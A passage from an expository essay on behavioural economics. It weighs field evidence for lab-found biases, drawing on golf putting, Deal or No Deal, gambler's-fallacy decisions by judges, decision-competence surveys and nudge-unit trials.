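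| Possible explanation | What Pope and Schweitzer compared | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| None tested yet | Putts from the same distance | 3.6 points |
| Some golfers putt better than others | Putts by the same golfer | 3.6 points |
| Earlier putts show how the ball rolls | Putts after the same number of earlier ones on the green | 2.6 points |
| Some holes have harder greens | Putts on the same hole in the same round | 2.9 points |
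| Birdie putts start from harder places | Putts from the same area of the green | 2.8 points |
| Golfers try less when far behind | Putts that would bring golfers to the same score | 3.0 points |

From the third row on, the figures also adjust for differences between golfers and for earlier putts. In another check, Pope and Schweitzer found 2,828 pairs of putts that started within an inch of each other on the same hole in the same round. Golfers sank 88.0% of the par putts and 83.5% of the birdie putts.

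The hardest alternative explanation to rule out is that golfers learn from the shot before the putt. A golfer putting for par has often just played a short shot onto the green and seen how the ball rolled. When Pope and Schweitzer kept only putts that followed shots of more than 50 or 100 yards, the gap shrank to between 0.6 and 0.8 points, though it was still statistically significant. They argue that loss aversion predicts a smaller gap in this sample, because it consists mostly of easier holes, where golfers expect to beat par. Even so, the effect could be well below the headline figure.

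Loss aversion explains other results better than a difference in difficulty does. The gap fell from 3.8 points in the first round to 2.1 in the fourth, when golfers probably focus less on par and more on other players' scores. Golfers also hit birdie putts more softly and left more of them short, as prospect theory predicts for people protecting a gain. Overconfidence would presumably make them hit harder.

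Of the 421 golfers, 94% putted worse for birdie than for par, as predicted, and the gap was no smaller among those with a better world ranking. Pope and Schweitzer calculated that the top 20 golfers of 2007 would each have earned about $640,000 (17.6%) more that year if they had scored one stroke better per tournament. They would save roughly that much by putting as well for birdie as for par, assuming they could do so without putting worse for par. Pope and Schweitzer acknowledge that concentration may be limited, in which case the bias costs golfers less.

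Two later studies support the finding. Elmore and Urbaczewski (2021), in *Loss Aversion in Professional Golf*, examined one hole at each of two courses that had hosted several US Opens. The organisers had changed each hole from a par 5 to a par 4 without fundamentally altering it, and the golfers' play showed significant loss aversion based on the par rating alone. Using the same green rules out several of the rival explanations, though weather and equipment can differ between years.

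Lee (2026), in *Loss Aversion and Learning in Professional Golf Putting*, studied 104,281 putts on the Korean professional tour. Golfers again did better when putting for par, and the advantage shrank but persisted when Lee looked only at first putts, before anyone could learn from a miss. The size of the effect is less reliable, because Lee's figures for par putts from 10 feet are hard to reconcile. Lee reports that golfers sank 46% of these putts, but 56% of the first putts and 79% of the second putts. Lee also had no data on the slope of the greens.

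### A game show with millions at stake

Television game shows can offer larger prizes than any university could pay. In *Deal or No Deal*, a contestant chooses one of 26 closed briefcases, which in the Dutch version hold prizes from one cent to €5 million. The contestant then opens the other briefcases a few at a time, and after each round a banker offers a sum to stop. The offer rises or falls with the prizes that remain. Post, van den Assem and colleagues (2008) analysed the decisions of 151 contestants in the Netherlands, Germany and the United States in *Deal or No Deal?*.

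The game show Deal or No Deal is unusually close to an experiment. Contestants know the odds, which investors and patients rarely do, and luck alone determines which prizes they eliminate. Under the standard version of expected utility theory, people's earlier luck should not affect how they choose between the same options. But Dutch contestants accepted 31% of offers when their luck had been ordinary, 14% when it had been bad and 25% when it had been good. The expected prize of one unlucky contestant, Frank, fell from about €102,000 to €2,500. Two rounds later he turned down a certain €6,000 for an even chance of €10 or €10,000, which is worth €5,005 on average, and he won €10.

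Prospect theory can explain this if reference points lag behind events. A contestant who was recently hoping for a fortune may still see €10,000 as a loss, and people tend to take more risks to avoid losses. Post and colleagues illustrate the idea with an even chance of €25,000 or €75,000, using Tversky and Kahneman's estimates from 1992:

| Contestant | Reference point | Smallest offer worth accepting |
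|---|---|---|
| Ordinary luck | €50,000 | €44,169 |
| Bad luck, still thinking of larger prizes | €75,000 | €52,255 |
| Good luck, still thinking of smaller prizes | €25,000 | €47,745 |

The gamble is worth €50,000 on average, so the unlucky contestant would refuse even an offer slightly above that. A model of this kind correctly predicted 85% of the Dutch contestants' decisions, compared with 76% for expected utility theory.

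That comparison makes prospect theory look slightly better than it should. Nobody can observe a reference point, so Post and colleagues had to estimate it from the same choices the theory was supposed to explain. They concede that expected utility theory might fit better with a less conventional formula. They also mention an analysis of the British show by Steffen Andersen and colleagues, which found no loss aversion under several plausible reference points. Contestants never risked their own money, so a loss meant only that they won less than they had hoped.

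The contestants were not typical of the public. American producers seem to have picked theirs partly for looks and personality. Before the last question of the Dutch qualifying quiz, the two remaining players could take a prize worth at least €20,000 and leave, so the more cautious ones may have dropped out. This selection could change how cautious contestants were on average, but it doesn't easily explain why the same people's willingness to gamble depended on their luck.

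### Judges, loan officers and umpires

The gambler's fallacy can also affect people who decide one case after another. Someone who thinks that a run of identical results is unlikely to occur by chance may become suspicious after approving several applications in a row, and reject the next. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue, in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, looked for this in decisions by asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires. If the order of cases is unrelated to their merits, approving one should not change the chance of approving the next. They found that people too often decided the opposite way from the previous case, which led to errors.

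The tendency to alternate was stronger after longer streaks, when consecutive cases were similar or close together in time, and among people with less experience or less incentive to be accurate. Experience and incentives therefore seem to have helped, although a higher ranking made no difference to golfers. Judges and umpires who alternate too often may have a better chance of correcting themselves, because their task is to be accurate and they don't need an unfamiliar formula to do it.

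Chen and colleagues considered whether quotas, learning or a wish to treat all parties fairly could produce the same pattern, and judged these less consistent with the evidence than the gambler's fallacy. They could not completely rule out a contrast effect, in which a case looks weaker because the judge has just heard a strong one. A judge who grants asylum has usually just heard a strong case, so the next may look weaker even if the judge has no false belief about streaks. In both explanations, an irrelevant earlier case influences the decision. The records are therefore good evidence that judges make a systematic error, but weaker evidence that this error is the gambler's fallacy found in experiments with imaginary dice.

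All three sets of records have this limitation to some degree. They show that people depart from a standard in real decisions, but researchers need a theory of what those people were thinking to identify the bias responsible.

### Do people who do badly on bias tests fare worse?

If laboratory tasks measure something that matters in life, people who do badly on them should also make worse decisions outside the laboratory. In 2007 Wändi Bruine de Bruin, Andrew Parker and Baruch Fischhoff tested this with 360 people aged 18 to 88, recruited through social-service and community organisations in Pittsburgh. The participants completed six tasks on imaginary decisions, including tests of framing, sunk costs and overconfidence. They also reported which of 41 bad outcomes, from blisters after sunburn to bankruptcy, they had experienced in the previous ten years.

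The researchers counted only outcomes that a person could have experienced. For example, they did not consider missed flights for someone who had never flown. People who scored better on the tasks reported fewer of these outcomes. The link persisted after the researchers controlled for demographic characteristics, fluid intelligence and accumulated knowledge, so the tasks apparently measured more than general ability.

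The same three researchers later examined the outcomes one by one in *Negative decision outcomes are more common among people with lower decision-making competence* (Parker, Bruine de Bruin and Fischhoff, 2015). They found that 33 of the 41 were less common among the better-scoring half of participants. Averaged over all the outcomes, the difference was 7.5%. But high scorers were more likely to owe over $5,000 on a credit card and to have got lost while driving.

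Income and social position make these results hard to interpret, since poor people face harder choices and have less protection when something goes wrong. In this sample, the correlation between test scores and low socio-economic status was −0.52. Even if the skill had no effect on people's lives, status alone would link scores with bad outcomes. If the correlation between low status and bad outcomes were 0.30, say, it would produce a correlation between scores and outcomes of

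−0.52 × 0.30 ≈ −0.16.

After Parker and colleagues adjusted for age and status, people with higher test scores were still less likely to report about three quarters of the bad outcomes, but most of the associations were weaker. Age was more strongly linked to bad outcomes than test scores were. After the adjustment, the outcomes most clearly linked to scores included eviction, foreclosure, leaving a job within a week and getting five or more speeding tickets.

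The adjustment was probably incomplete, because Parker and colleagues inferred status from the organisation through which they had recruited each person. They also relied on participants to remember and admit their misfortunes. Misfortunes could also lower scores, if people who have recently lost their home find it harder to concentrate on a test. The score covers more than biases, since one of the six tasks measures how well people apply a stated rule to choose between products, which is closer to careful reading than to resisting an intuition.

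The economists Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman measured 17 potential biases in a nationally representative panel of Americans, then measured them again almost three years later, which helps to separate lasting tendencies from careless answers. Nearly everybody showed several biases. People who showed more of them were worse off, both by objective measures of their finances and by their own account, even after Stango and Zinman allowed for cognitive skills, personality, age and financial resources.

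This conflicts with the 27-country study led by Ruggeri, in which people who had escaped childhood poverty showed about as many biases as those who had not. That study's measure was probably noisier, and escaping poverty depends on much besides good decisions. The correlational evidence suggests a link, though probably a modest one. Loss tolerance had a similarly weak link with gambling and financial shocks in the American survey by Chapman and colleagues. None of these studies shows that removing a bias would make anyone better off.

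### What happened when governments applied the research

Governments have tried to use findings about biases to change behaviour, often through nudges such as a simpler letter, a reminder or a comparison with what other people do. *RCTs to scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared randomised trials of nudges published in academic journals with every eligible randomised trial run by two large American "nudge units", one working with federal agencies and the other mainly with cities. In one trial, a city sent people a postcard encouraging them to repair their homes.

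| | Academic journals | Nudge units |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 26 | 126 |
| Participants | 505,337 | Over 23 million |
| Median number of people per nudge | 484 | 10,006 |
| Smallest effect a typical trial could reliably detect | 6.3 points | 0.8 points |
| Average effect | 8.7 points | 1.4 points |

An effect of 1.4 percentage points means that out of every 1,000 people who received a nudge, 14 did something they would not otherwise have done, such as enrolling in a programme. This raises the usual response by 8%, which can be worthwhile if a better letter costs no more to send.

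DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap between the averages to selective publication, made worse by low statistical power, which is also a problem in small studies of the biases themselves. Among the trials published in journals, more than four times as many had a best result just above the conventional threshold for significance as just below it. The nudge units' results showed no such jump, and 87% of their trials had never appeared in an academic paper.

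The 70% figure depends on the statistical model. An earlier version of the paper, *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2020), found that publication bias could account for the whole gap. Correcting for that bias cut the average effect in journals from nearly 9 points to 3.2, but the standard error was 1.9, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 7. The published paper attributes most of the remaining gap to differences between the nudges. Academics more often dealt with people in person or changed how options were arranged, whereas the nudge units mostly sent letters and emails.

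Researchers had also overestimated the effect of the nudge units' work. When DellaVigna and Linos asked people to forecast the average effect, the median guess was 4 percentage points. Nudge practitioners guessed 1.95, which was much closer, presumably because they knew about the trials that had failed.

These results don't show that the underlying biases are also a sixth as large as the journals suggest, because a nudge tests an application of the research. A letter can fail because people never open it or don't want what it offers, even if the framing effect it relies on exists. A reminder can also work because people had forgotten, without any bias being involved. Most of the nudge units' letters combined several ideas, so a result can't be traced to one of them. DellaVigna and Linos also left out changes to defaults, which tend to have larger effects and which the nudge units could rarely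 make.

The comparison is not between the laboratory and the world either, since both columns describe trials of interventions.

### The dispute between Levitt and List and their critics

Economists have argued about the wider question since 2007, when Steven Levitt and John List gave reasons why people might behave differently in the laboratory than elsewhere. Participants know they are being watched and may worry about appearing selfish. The context is unfamiliar, the stakes are low, and the people who volunteer may be unusual. In 2008, in a passage that Pope and Schweitzer quote, Levitt and List extended the doubt to biases, warning that "these laboratory findings might fail to generalize to real markets".

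The best-known direct comparison of behaviour inside and outside the laboratory comes from List's work with sports card dealers. In an experiment, dealers who were offered more money for a card supplied a better one, apparently returning the kindness. When List's buyers made similar offers in the ordinary marketplace, where dealers did not know they were being studied, the dealers were less generous, and those with little local reputation to protect hardly responded to higher offers.

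Armin Falk and James Heckman replied in 2009 that field data are not automatically more general. A market for sports cards is also one setting with its own participants, and people are often watched outside the laboratory too. They added that experimenters can test most of the objections by varying the stakes, the participants or the degree of scrutiny. In 2015 Colin Camerer reviewed studies that had closely matched a laboratory task with a similar situation outside the laboratory, and concluded that the results usually agreed. He also reanalysed List's data on the card dealers and argued that the evidence of a difference between the laboratory and the market was weaker than List had claimed.

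At the University of Zurich, Matthias Benz and Stephan Meier compared students' giving in an experiment with their gifts to two university funds. Students who gave more in the experiment tended to have given more to the funds, but the correlation was modest. An experiment can therefore help predict who is more generous, but it doesn't show how much anyone will give.

Much of this dispute is about generosity and fairness, so it bears only indirectly on errors of judgement. A dealer who knows that a researcher is watching has a reason to be kinder, but no reason to commit the conjunction fallacy. If anything, being watched should make people more careful, and laboratory studies would then understate such errors. Levitt and List's points about experience and unfamiliar settings apply more directly to biases. The best support for these points comes from List's souvenir experiments, in which card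 dealers traded freely and novices did not.

*Deal or No Deal* allows a closer comparison for choices about risk. Post and colleagues had students at Erasmus University in Rotterdam play the game in front of an audience, with a host and real prizes, following the scenarios from the Dutch broadcasts. The average prize was about €40 in one experiment and €400 in the other, against roughly €400,000 on television. Both good and bad luck made the students more willing to gamble, as they had the contestants. Students in the version with smaller prizes accepted 3% of offers after bad luck, 21% after ordinary luck and 19% after good luck.

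The level of caution did not carry over as well. Students played for 6.9 rounds on average, compared with 5.2 for the Dutch contestants. Higher stakes may explain this, but multiplying the students' prizes by ten made no difference to when they stopped, so how contestants were selected or the pressure of television may also have mattered. Andersen and colleagues compared the British show with related laboratory experiments. Both groups seemed to consider whether they would reach some target sum, but the laboratory participants gave this much more weight.
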